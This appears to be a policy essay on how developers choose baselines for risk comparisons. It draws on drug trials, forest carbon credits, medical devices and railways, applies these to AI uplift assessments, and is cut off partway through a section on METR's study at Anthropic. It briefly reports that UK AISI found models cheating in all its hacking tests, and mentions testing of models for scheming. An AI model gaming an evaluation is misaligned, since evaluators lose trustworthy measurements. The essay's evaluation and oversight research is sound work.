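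Drug trials compare a drug with a placebo or an existing drug, and the company paying for the trial usually has a large say in the choice. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the trials. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug had done better. The sponsor's drug won in 27, and trials of the same two drugs sometimes had opposite results depending on which company was the sponsor.

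Heres and colleagues then looked for features of the trials that might have helped the sponsor, and found several in the doses. A drug looks ineffective if the dose is too low and causes side effects if it is too high. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2–6 mg a day in its own trials. Its competitors consistently gave patients more, in some trials up to 12 mg, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that going above 8 mg increased side effects without working any better. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Short trials also favor drugs that patients can start at full strength over drugs whose dose doctors have to raise gradually.

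A sponsor can also make the test easier. In a non-inferiority trial, the company only has to show that its drug is not much worse than the comparison drug, and it decides in advance how much worse is acceptable. Heres and colleagues criticised two trials in which a drug could have passed with just over 60% of its rival's effect. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials of this general type had favourable results. An AI developer that reports no meaningful uplift over existing models is making a similar claim.

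Much of this has innocent explanations. The earliest trials of risperidone probably began before anyone knew the best dose, and later ones often followed the dose range on the manufacturer's package insert. A company also knows its own drug better than its rival's. Heres and colleagues thought most of the flaws were subtle and not deliberate attempts to mislead, and they stressed that they could not prove any flaw had changed a result. The trials without company funding also had problems, such as groups as small as nine patients.

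### Separating the funder from the comparison

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders, to rule out the possibility that companies win more often simply because they have better drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

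Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without that involvement. The gap was 39% in comparisons that included independent trials, but 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with each other. If interests matter, the gap should be larger among industry-funded trials, because a rival company has a reason to favour the competing drug, while an independent researcher has no reason to favour either.

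Oostrom attributes most of the gap to trials that companies never published. Including them would shrink the gap by 50% to 90%, depending on how many there are. Doses, trial length and the kinds of patients enrolled explained only about 4% of it. That estimate is very uncertain, and Oostrom could not observe every feature of a trial, but it is a reason to doubt that unfair doses were the main problem.

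Because this method holds the competing drug fixed, it cannot show whether companies choose weak competing drugs. Oostrom's *Online Appendix* examines that separately, using the competing treatments' results in other trials. Manufacturers tested their drugs against treatments that were 0.13 standard deviations weaker than those other funders chose for the same drugs. Of these studies, this comes closest to measuring an interested party's choice of baseline. Some of the difference may be innocent, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that companies seeking approval for an antidepressant test it against both a placebo and standard treatment.

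The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, and did better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who gets which treatment). Those checks concern how well researchers carried out a trial, so a trial can pass all of them and still compare a new drug with the wrong dose of an old one.

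*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant overall link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But trials in which the funder could influence the design, conduct, analysis or reporting exaggerated the effect by about 12% on average. The researchers want others to confirm this result before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, a company's control over a trial affects the results more than its funding does. The method probably misses much of the advantage a company gains by testing its treatment against a weak competitor, because it compares trials that address roughly the same question.

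### Forest carbon credits

The baseline matters even more in the market for forest carbon credits, because it directly determines how much a developer can sell. Under schemes known as REDD+, a project protects a threatened forest and sells credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Since nobody can observe how much forest would have disappeared without the project, the developer predicts it, often by extending past trends. Leaving aside adjustments,

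forest credited as saved = predicted loss without the project − observed loss

Suppose a developer predicts that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without its project, and the forest actually loses 400. The project earns credits for 600 hectares. If similar unprotected forests lost only 500 hectares, the project saved only 100. If the developer had predicted a loss of 2,000 hectares, the project would have earned credits for 1,600 without protecting any more trees.

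As in AI, the developer benefits from a baseline that makes the world without its product look worse.

West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, compared the deforestation predicted by 12 projects' baselines with what happened in comparable forests. Brazil's government had cut deforestation sharply after 2004, but the baselines relied on the higher rates from before, so the projects were in effect earning credits for the government's work. According to Mongabay's *REDD+ carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020), the projects' claims were therefore seriously overstated.

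West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, extended the test to six other countries. For each project site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas chosen so that its past deforestation matched the site's. They checked that deforestation in the site and its control had moved together before the project started, then compared the two afterwards. Only 6 of the 26 sites showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls.

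The developers of the 18 projects with enough information to recalculate credits had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the controls as the baseline instead of the developers' predictions, only 5.5 million of those credits, about 6%, represented real reductions. By November 2021 the projects had issued 62 million credits, and buyers had used at least 14.6 million of them to offset emissions.

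### Objections to the forest studies

Certifiers and some researchers objected strongly. Verra, which runs the standard behind these credits, argued in its technical review that developers' early predictions are a poor measure of over-crediting because it issues credits only for reductions that projects deliver. This is a fair criticism of comparisons that use the 89 million expected credits. But the standard calculates delivered reductions from the same kind of baseline, so an inflated baseline still produces too many credits. The 5.5 million is only about 9% even of the 62 million credits issued.

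*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) identified two calculation errors and argued that the share of real credits should be 62% higher. It also pointed out that West and colleagues had generalized from a non-random sample of 24 of the 103 projects that Verra had registered. *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. 2023*, which Verra published, raised a similar objection to the sample.

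Raising 6% by 62% gives about 10%, which is still low, and later studies with larger samples found similar figures. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. Eos reported that preserved forest could account for only 13.2% of those projects' credits. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reported that developers had oversold credits roughly tenfold, though its researchers stressed that many of the projects had slowed deforestation.

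West and colleagues give three possible reasons for the inflated baselines: poor forecasting, rules that fixed a baseline for ten years while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation to sell more credits. Their data cannot distinguish among the three, so this evidence does not prove that developers cheated. West (2025) argues that flexible methods left ample room for manipulation, but acknowledges that some projects are exceptions.

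Selection could also produce over-crediting without any dishonesty. Suppose developers forecast baselines honestly but make random errors in both directions. A project whose baseline is too low will earn few credits and may never attract investors, while one whose baseline is too high will look profitable and go ahead. The baselines of the surviving projects will then be too high on average.

### Medical devices and railways

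In medical devices, the main concern is a gradual drift in the baseline. Most moderate-risk devices in the United States reach the market without a clinical trial, through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer names an earlier device, the predicate, and must convince the FDA that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device.

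*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for a hip implant that its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010. The chain ran through 95 devices over more than five decades. Each device had to resemble its predicates, but the process did not require anyone to compare the last device with the first.

Studies of recalls give some idea of the consequences. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of 113 recalls of the most serious kind between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). That does not show that 510(k) devices fail more often, because far more devices take this route than the stricter one. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) offer better evidence on predicates, finding that a device was about six times as likely to have a serious recall if its predicate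 had also had one. Part of that may be because some types of device are riskier than others, and a manufacturer has to choose a predicate of the same type.

European railways also compare new systems with existing ones, under the GAMAB principle that Williams and colleagues cite as a precedent for marginal risk. A new system must be "globally at least as good", so it can be worse in one respect if it is at least as safe overall. EU rules on railway risk restrict which existing system a company may use as the reference. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, operate in similar conditions, and still qualify for approval today. An independent assessment body reviews how the company has applied the rules.

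The railway rule prevents the baseline from drifting by requiring that the reference system would still qualify today. If standards rise, an old signalling system stops being a valid reference, however many companies still use it. Having a regulator is not enough without this requirement. The FDA also has to approve each comparison, but manufacturers have been able to name a predicate that its own maker had voluntarily recalled. In 2023 the FDA proposed guidance to discourage the use of predicates with design-related recalls. The same rule for AI would stop a developer from using a rival's poorly protected model as its baseline unless a regulator would still approve that model.

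### Taking the choice away

The reform with the best evidence so far let companies keep choosing the comparison but made it harder for them to hide the results. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was significantly smaller after that. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other rules and practices changed at about the same time, including a 2007 law that required many trials to report their results.

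The European Union has gone further and given public bodies a say in the comparison. Under its health technology assessment rules, which began to apply to cancer drugs and advanced therapies in January 2025, member states jointly assess how a new drug compares with existing treatments. They specify the patients, competing treatments and outcomes, and the company must submit evidence on them.

A company might still have tested its drug against something other than the required competitor, because it usually designs its main trial years before the assessment begins. It then has to rely on an indirect comparison. If its trial compared the new drug with a placebo, and an older trial compared the required competitor with a placebo, statisticians can estimate how the two drugs would compare, but less reliably than in a direct trial. The first assessments under the rules mostly concern trials designed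 before companies knew what the member states would ask for, so they provide little evidence of whether the reform improves trials. Companies can now also seek joint scientific advice while planning a trial, which should help more.

In forest conservation, West and colleagues suggested that government agencies set baselines for whole regions, which would leave developers less room for gaming and make projects less likely to take credit for what a government has achieved. They also considered baselines that track deforestation in matched forests as it happens, but warned that someone could deliberately degrade the comparison forest to make a project look better.

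Verra adopted part of the first idea in November 2023. According to Third World Network, Verra itself leads the setting of baselines under the new method, and projects do not have to be linked to any government programme. The method forecasts deforestation for a whole region and allocates the expected loss among its forests according to their risk. Projects can therefore no longer claim, together, to have saved more forest than the region was expected to lose. Finding out whether the new baselines are accurate will take several years of observed deforestation. Verra also has a financial interest, because it charges a fee for the credits it issues, although it has less reason than a developer to favour any particular project.

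### How far the evidence applies to AI

Some of these lessons apply easily to AI because they don't depend on the details of drugs or forests. For example, selection could affect AI releases in the same way as forest projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten models each add 5 points of risk, and that honest assessments of them range from 2 to 8 points. If developers release only the models assessed at 4 points or less, every released model will be riskier than assessed, even though the assessments were honest. Better forecasting would reduce this problem.

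Cochrane's finding that industry trials passed the usual quality checks is also relevant to AI risk assessments. A reviewer who checks only how well a developer ran an uplift trial won't notice if the comparison group's tools made the uplift look small.

The size of the bias in other fields does not carry over to AI. A forest developer earns more for every hectare it adds to its baseline, while an AI developer benefits less directly, through cheaper safeguards or an earlier launch, and may lose customers if it seems careless. AI developers have also sometimes interpreted their own rules strictly, as OpenAI did when it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The 49% advantage of sponsored drugs arose largely because unfavorable trials went unpublished, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many unfavorable tests they have left out of their reports.

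It would also be hard to repeat these studies for AI, because there are so few major releases. Heres and colleagues could be confident that 27 wins out of 30 were not luck. If developers chose the more favourable of two reasonable baselines in all five of five AI releases, the probability of this happening with random choices would be 1 in 32. That is suggestive, but five releases from one or two companies would hardly represent the industry, and people would disagree about which baselines were reasonable. Oostrom's method requires parties with different interests to make the same comparison. AI has few such cases, and in those, such as METR's and Anthropic's figures for research speed, the parties often measured different things.

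Forest researchers also had the advantage of eventually seeing what happened to similar forests without a project. AI has no equivalent, though for common crimes such as fraud, researchers may at least be able to compare trends before and after a model's release. For an engineered pandemic, there are no past cases involving AI, and even several years without an attack would not show whether a developer's baseline was accurate. If a developer put the annual chance of such an attack without its model at 1%, and the true figure was 0.1%, the chance of seeing no attack in ten years would be about 90% under the developer's figure and 99% under the true one.

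## How an independent baseline could be built

A baseline for the most serious AI harms may be impossible to check even after the release, so it has to be sound beforehand. An independent body could build a single baseline for all companies to use. No institution does this yet, but governments, researchers and the European Union already have several of the parts needed to build one.

### A procedure

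The body would first specify the actor and the task, before anyone knows how the new model performs. In the invented example, the actors are novices, who succeed at one harmful task 2% of the time with no AI, 9% with today's best free model and 10% with the new model. Experts would need a separate baseline.

It would then keep a dated register of the models and tools that a novice could get and use, including the safeguards the public encounters. Suppose a closed model would let novices succeed 12% of the time if it never refused, but its safeguards stop 80% of them, who carry on without AI and succeed 2% of the time. Novices with access to that model succeed only 4% of the time overall (0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2%), so the free model is still the best tool they have. For open-weight models, the register should include any copy with its refusals removed that a novice could easily find.

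Evaluators need to put the same effort into eliciting the capabilities of every model on the register, or the baseline will be too low. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without its developer's prompt. Equal effort therefore requires letting prompts differ between models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) acknowledges that its tests probably underestimated the open models slightly, because the team made no special effort to improve their performance.

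An equal budget is also ambiguous, because it could mean equal tokens (short pieces of text) or equal cost. UK AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated network. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, so the body should compare models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of tokens. Someone also has to review what the models did, since UK AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

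Developers could share a comparison group. Detecting a rise in success rate from 2% to 10% takes about 135 people per group, so four companies would need 1,080 people for separate trials but 675 if they shared one comparison group. However, an error in the shared group would affect every result. If 4% of its members happened to succeed instead of 2%, all four models would appear to add two percentage points less than they do. The trials would also have to use the same tasks and recruit similar people at about the same time, because novices' experience with AI keeps changing.

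To estimate switching, the body could let some participants choose their own tools and record what they pick. It could also use download figures. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own. Attackers may search harder than ordinary users, so such figures are only a rough guide.

Finally, the body would decide in advance when to update the rolling baseline, perhaps every January and July, so that a developer could not improve its result by waiting a few weeks for a rival's release. Spacing out the updates would also reveal some of the accumulated increase that a continuously rolling baseline hides. In the earlier example, where eight releases each added a point, comparison with a baseline frozen at 4% after the second release would flag the sixth, which reached 8%. The fixed baseline would change only if something other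 than AI altered novices' chances.

### What the published table would look like

Suppose the body recruits 1,000 novices for each of three groups, one with no AI, one with the best free model and one with the new model. It can't recreate 2023 conditions, so it uses old downloadable models and earlier trials to estimate the 2023 success rate at between 2% and 5%. It also estimates that half of attackers would have used the free model and the rest no AI, though the share using the free model could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. As before, all attackers switch to the new model once it is out.

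| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Added by the new model | Plausible range | Does the new model double the chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8 points | 6 to 10 points | Yes |
| Fixed: best models of 2023 | 3% | 7 points | 3 to 10 points | Probably |
| Rolling: best free model on the register | 9% | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.6 points | No |
| Expected mix of free model and no AI | 5.5% | 4.5 points | 1 to 8 points | Unclear |

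The table should also give the success rate with the new model, which is 10%, with a range of about 8% to 12%. A company could still argue that only the one-point increase matters to its release decision, but readers would see the other three rows too. Publishing the table would not settle which row should trigger stronger safeguards. That depends on how much risk society will accept and who should bear the cost of reducing it, which no trial can measure.

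Even with 3,000 participants, the comparison with the free model is imprecise, but publishing the range would at least make that obvious to readers.

### Government comparisons

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, has published comparisons of Chinese and American models in which the testers, not the developer, chose the reference models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first results in September 2025. CAISI then published similar studies of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and in July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI.

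| Model tested | Reference models | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | To compare Chinese and American AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Three of the same American models, plus the DeepSeek models | Results already in hand |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cost | GPT-5.4 mini | The only American model to pass a filter for performance and price |
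| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, by UK AISI | Earlier closed models with similar scores | To measure the lag in months |
| Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and leading American models | GLM-5.2 had been the open model best at hacking |

The results for Kimi K2 Thinking are a good reason to include several reference models. On one of CAISI's two hacking tests, the model scored 50.5%, 15 points below GPT-5 but 8 points above gpt-oss, the best open-weight model in the comparison. On the other it scored 40%, well below both. A reader interested in competition between countries would compare it with GPT-5, while someone who wants to know what the release added to the models attackers could already get for free would compare it with gpt-oss. The two tests lead to opposite conclusions about that second comparison.

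CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes close to measuring how much a developer's choice of benchmarks matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to CAISI (2026). On CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it was about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results, but its presentation wasn't entirely neutral, since one chart shows benchmarks from that set on which DeepSeek's model lagged. A study of one model also can't establish whether developers generally choose flattering tests.

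For its cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek's on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. Anyone can check a rule like that, which makes it better than an unexplained choice. However, this rule removed the expensive American models, so the result can't show how much less DeepSeek's models cost than those.

CAISI treated safeguards more carefully in its study of GLM-5.2. It switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, then switched them on to measure what the public could get from the models. It ran the open models the way someone who had downloaded them would, but did not remove their trained refusals. An attacker might remove them, so the safeguard results are a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

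The test of Kimi K3 had to be smaller because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Its overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than the others. On that benchmark, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI alone had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Small differences in how testers run a model can evidently change its score by a few points, so whoever runs the register should record the full set-up of each test and retest old models alongside new ones.

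UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 models but does not compare named ones. It tracks the best results so far in each field. In biology and chemistry, it also compares them with the results of people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. This approach avoids choosing a reference model, but it can't show what any particular release adds. The institute also ran its own trial, in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet-only group's odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol.

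Such trials could supply the shared comparison groups. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national institutes keep secure registries of evaluation results and review study plans before data collection. The institutes could then give several developers the same tasks and comparison group without publishing the dangerous details. Four of the nine public evaluations the team lists omit the sample size, which shows the need for these measures.

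### The European rules on reference models

The European Union has already restricted which models a developer may use as a reference. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rules that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission had appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. A company that signs the code can skip some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company picks the reference, which has to meet three conditions:

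- It was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about it. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

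The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. It has to leave a margin for uncertainty and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified.

If a model qualifies, the company doesn't need to have independent evaluators test it or give them free access to it after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report. These exemptions are sensible for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But if a model qualifies because of a mistaken comparison, the exemptions also exclude the people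 most likely to notice the mistake.

The rules contain some protection against gradual drift. If a company skips parts of the full assessment for a model, that model has arguably not completed one, so it could not become the reference for the next model. The American 510(k) process does allow this kind of chaining for medical devices. If a reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The exception for models released before July 2025 weakens this protection, because those models can serve as references without having passed a full assessment.

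The code's separate rule on security is much looser. Companies don't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The downloadable model need not be safe, so a careless open-weight release can lower the security required of every company with a weaker model.

### Estimating absolute risk instead

An assessor could try to avoid choosing a reference model by estimating the total harm to expect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors list the hazards that could arise from a model's abilities, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. Because data is scarce, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each perhaps ten times as high as the one below. This reflects the uncertainty better than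 a precise guess, but a single band from 1% to 10% would contain every success rate in the table.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. For phishing, the quantities might include how convincing the messages are, how well criminals target them, how many they send and how well filters work. New evidence that filters catch more messages would lower the estimated harm without anyone rebuilding the model.

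The probabilistic model that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 shows where a baseline re-enters the calculation. It divides cybercrime into separate routes of attack and calculates the yearly harm from each by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. An attacker has to get through every stage of a route, so the model calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of passing each stage. If either of two methods could get an attacker through a stage, the chance of passing it is one minus the chance that both fail. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for one route.

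| Input | No AI | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting in by phishing | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of getting in through a software flaw | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of getting in by either | 28% | 44% |
| Chance of completing the attack once in | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of success | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Attempts a year | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm a year | $2.8 billion | $5.28 billion |

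The difference is about $2.5 billion a year, which the assessor would then adjust for the type of release. Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier of 1 for public access over the internet, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights.

The left-hand column is a no-AI baseline that someone had to choose. Suppose criminals with today's free models would make 115,000 attempts and succeed 4.2% of the time. Expected harm without the new model is then $4.83 billion, and the new model adds only $0.45 billion. Reporting only the total of $5.28 billion avoids subtracting a baseline, but most of that harm would happen without the new model, so the total is a poor guide to whether withholding the model would help.

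The choice of data can also determine the baseline. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased that cost by 1% would add $5 billion, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The same 1% increase would add only $166 million to the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024. The team rightly treats the FBI figure as a lower limit, but a developer who used it as the baseline could make the same model look about 30 times less harmful.

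The team labels the $500 billion a no-AI baseline, but the estimate dates from early 2026, when criminals had already been using AI for some time. In early 2025, for instance, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to attack 17 organisations in a month. So the baseline probably includes some AI-assisted crime.

Expert judgement also depends on a baseline, because experts asked how often an attack would succeed "without the model" have to imagine some other set of tools. If one imagines a search engine and another a downloadable chatbot, averaging their answers mixes two baselines. The question has to specify the tools and the date, so even an absolute estimate needs something like the register.

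### Common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want their model to support common minimum thresholds. All companies would use the same measurement procedure and the same minimum standard, though any could set a stricter one. This would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by adopting a weaker rule or one that nobody can check.

They found cyberattacks more promising for this than biological weapons, for which they could not support a number. OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, although only Google's includes a counterfactual. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at Google or Anthropic, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. For automated research, the team proposes measuring whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress, which requires agreement on what period counts as normal.

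A common threshold would stop each company from choosing its own baseline, but it would give whoever set the model's inputs great influence over every company. The team says its present values are illustrative and that better ones should come from structured expert elicitation, incident records and audited tests of safeguards. Until then, the method is more useful for finding out why two companies disagree than for deciding whether either may release an AI model.

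### Obstacles

Large trials are expensive. If 3,000 novices each attended 39 four-hour sessions, as participants in the largest laboratory trial could, the 468,000 hours would cost about $9.4 million in wages alone at $20 an hour. A leading AI company could afford this, but a small developer or a university probably could not, which is another reason to share comparison groups. Computer-based tasks would be much cheaper but would not test the physical work.

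Delay is harder to solve with money, because the best free model may have changed by the time a trial finishes. The body could measure the no-AI group once a year and use quicker automated tests to decide which models belong on the register. It would need to check periodically that those tests still predict what people can do.

The body also depends on developers for access to closed models, especially versions with the safeguards switched off. If some companies don't cooperate, the register will have poor information about their models. The body can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so an incomplete register could exaggerate those models' share of the danger.

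A public register of the tools that most help novices cause harm would show attackers which tools to use. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for a similar reason. The body could publish success rates without naming the models, and give the names to regulators. This would have little downside for biology, where attackers may not know which model is best. It would achieve less for hacking, since public leaderboards already rank models and UK AISI itself has named the best-performing open models.

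Governments are interested parties too. When CAISI's first DeepSeek study came out, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower costs on most of the tests it compared. Its estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability also roughly agrees with UK AISI's. But both institutes belong to allied governments, and a Chinese developer might reasonably doubt that either would choose reference models impartially.

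A developer's rivals also have interests, but these could be useful if they conflict. The testing body could let the developer, a competitor and an outside critic each nominate reference models before testing begins, then test all of them under the same conditions. Developers would find it much harder to dismiss the results of a joint study by American, British and Chinese institutes, though such a study would be more difficult to arrange.

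## How outsiders could audit a developer's baseline

Until an independent body builds a common baseline, developers will keep choosing their own, and outsiders can only check those choices. In a baseline audit, the auditor checks whether the developer had good reasons for its baseline and whether the conclusion would hold under other reasonable baselines. This takes much less work than building a baseline, because it mostly involves reading records and redoing calculations. But an auditor can't recover evidence that nobody collected, such as results from a test group without AI, and can only report that it is missing.

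### What an auditor would ask

The auditor would first ask whether the developer fixed the baseline before it knew the results. Suppose a company has five free models that could serve as its reference, novices succeed 9% of the time with each, and the company tests each one on 135 people. The measured rates will differ by chance, and the highest will average about 12%. If the company then picks that model, reasonably assuming that attackers would want the best one, its own model at 10% will look weaker than what attackers already have, even though nobody has cheated. The company could avoid this error by naming the reference model in advance or by retesting the chosen model on new people.

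A dated test plan is the best evidence of when a developer chose its baseline, but developers test models throughout training and may know roughly how a model will perform long before the formal assessment. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. An auditor who arrives that late has to take the developer's word for when it chose the baseline.

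The auditor would also ask why the developer chose these reference models and which others it rejected. Since a strong reference model makes the new one look harmless, the auditor should check whether attackers could get each reference model and use it without its safeguards. A public register of available models would make this check quick.

To check whether the developer put equal effort into eliciting each model's abilities, an auditor needs the full set-up of every test. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, has said that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Unequal effort isn't always a reason to reject a result, so the auditor also needs to work out which conclusion it favors. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, the unequal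 effort worked against the company's own conclusion.

If the developer ran a human trial, the auditor would ask who was in the comparison group, what tools they had, how much experience they had with AI, and how the developer kept them from using it. The auditor would also ask how the developer counted missing answers. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative in its staff survey. In a small trial, a few missing results can greatly change the outcome. Suppose 12 of 135 people succeed in the comparison group and 14 of 135 succeed with the new model, but another ten in the new-model group never submit results. If the developer counts those ten as failures, the success rate with the new model is about 1.2 times the comparison group's. If all ten succeeded, it is twice the comparison group's. That extreme is unlikely, but a developer that reports only the first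 figure hides how much the result depends on those ten people.

### Which baseline would reverse the conclusion

The last question is the most useful because an auditor can often answer it from the developer's own numbers. In the invented example, the company says its model doesn't need stronger safeguards because novices succeed 10% of the time with it and 9% with the best free model, which is well short of a doubling. An auditor could change the assumptions one at a time, then change some of them together. "Better tools" here means more careful elicitation, which raises success with the new model from 10% to 12%.

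| What the auditor changes | Baseline | New model | Ratio | Does the new model double the chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 10% | 1.1 | No |
| The reference is the best models of 2023 | 3% | 10% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 50% of attackers would have used no AI | 5.5% | 10% | 1.8 | No |
| 60% of attackers would have used no AI | 4.8% | 10% | 2.1 | Yes |
| Better tools for the new model | 9% | 12% | 1.3 | No |
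| Better tools for the new model, and 50% would have used no AI | 5.5% | 12% | 2.2 | Yes |
| The same, with equally better tools for the free model | 6.4% | 12% | 1.9 | No |

The better tools and the 50% share reverse the conclusion only when combined, so changing one assumption at a time would have missed the result in the sixth row. Giving the free model the same improvement, from 9% to 10.8%, restores the original conclusion. The auditor therefore can't tell which conclusion holds without knowing whether elicitation was equal.

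An auditor can reduce the table to a break-even point, the share of attackers who would have gone without AI at which the company's conclusion stops holding. With the company's own figures, that point is 57%. It falls to 43% if only the new model gets better tools, and to about 55% if both models do. In the example, an independent body's best estimate of the actual share was 30% to 70%. The auditor should therefore report that the company's conclusion depends on attackers' habits, which nobody has measured well, rather than that the conclusion is wrong.

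Someone still has to decide which baselines are reasonable, because an auditor who can try any assumption can overturn almost any conclusion, and one who wants a particular result might do so. It would help if auditors, like developers, wrote down their alternative baselines and the evidence for them before calculating the results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest thing so far to a baseline audit is METR's study of whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research compared with an earlier period. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

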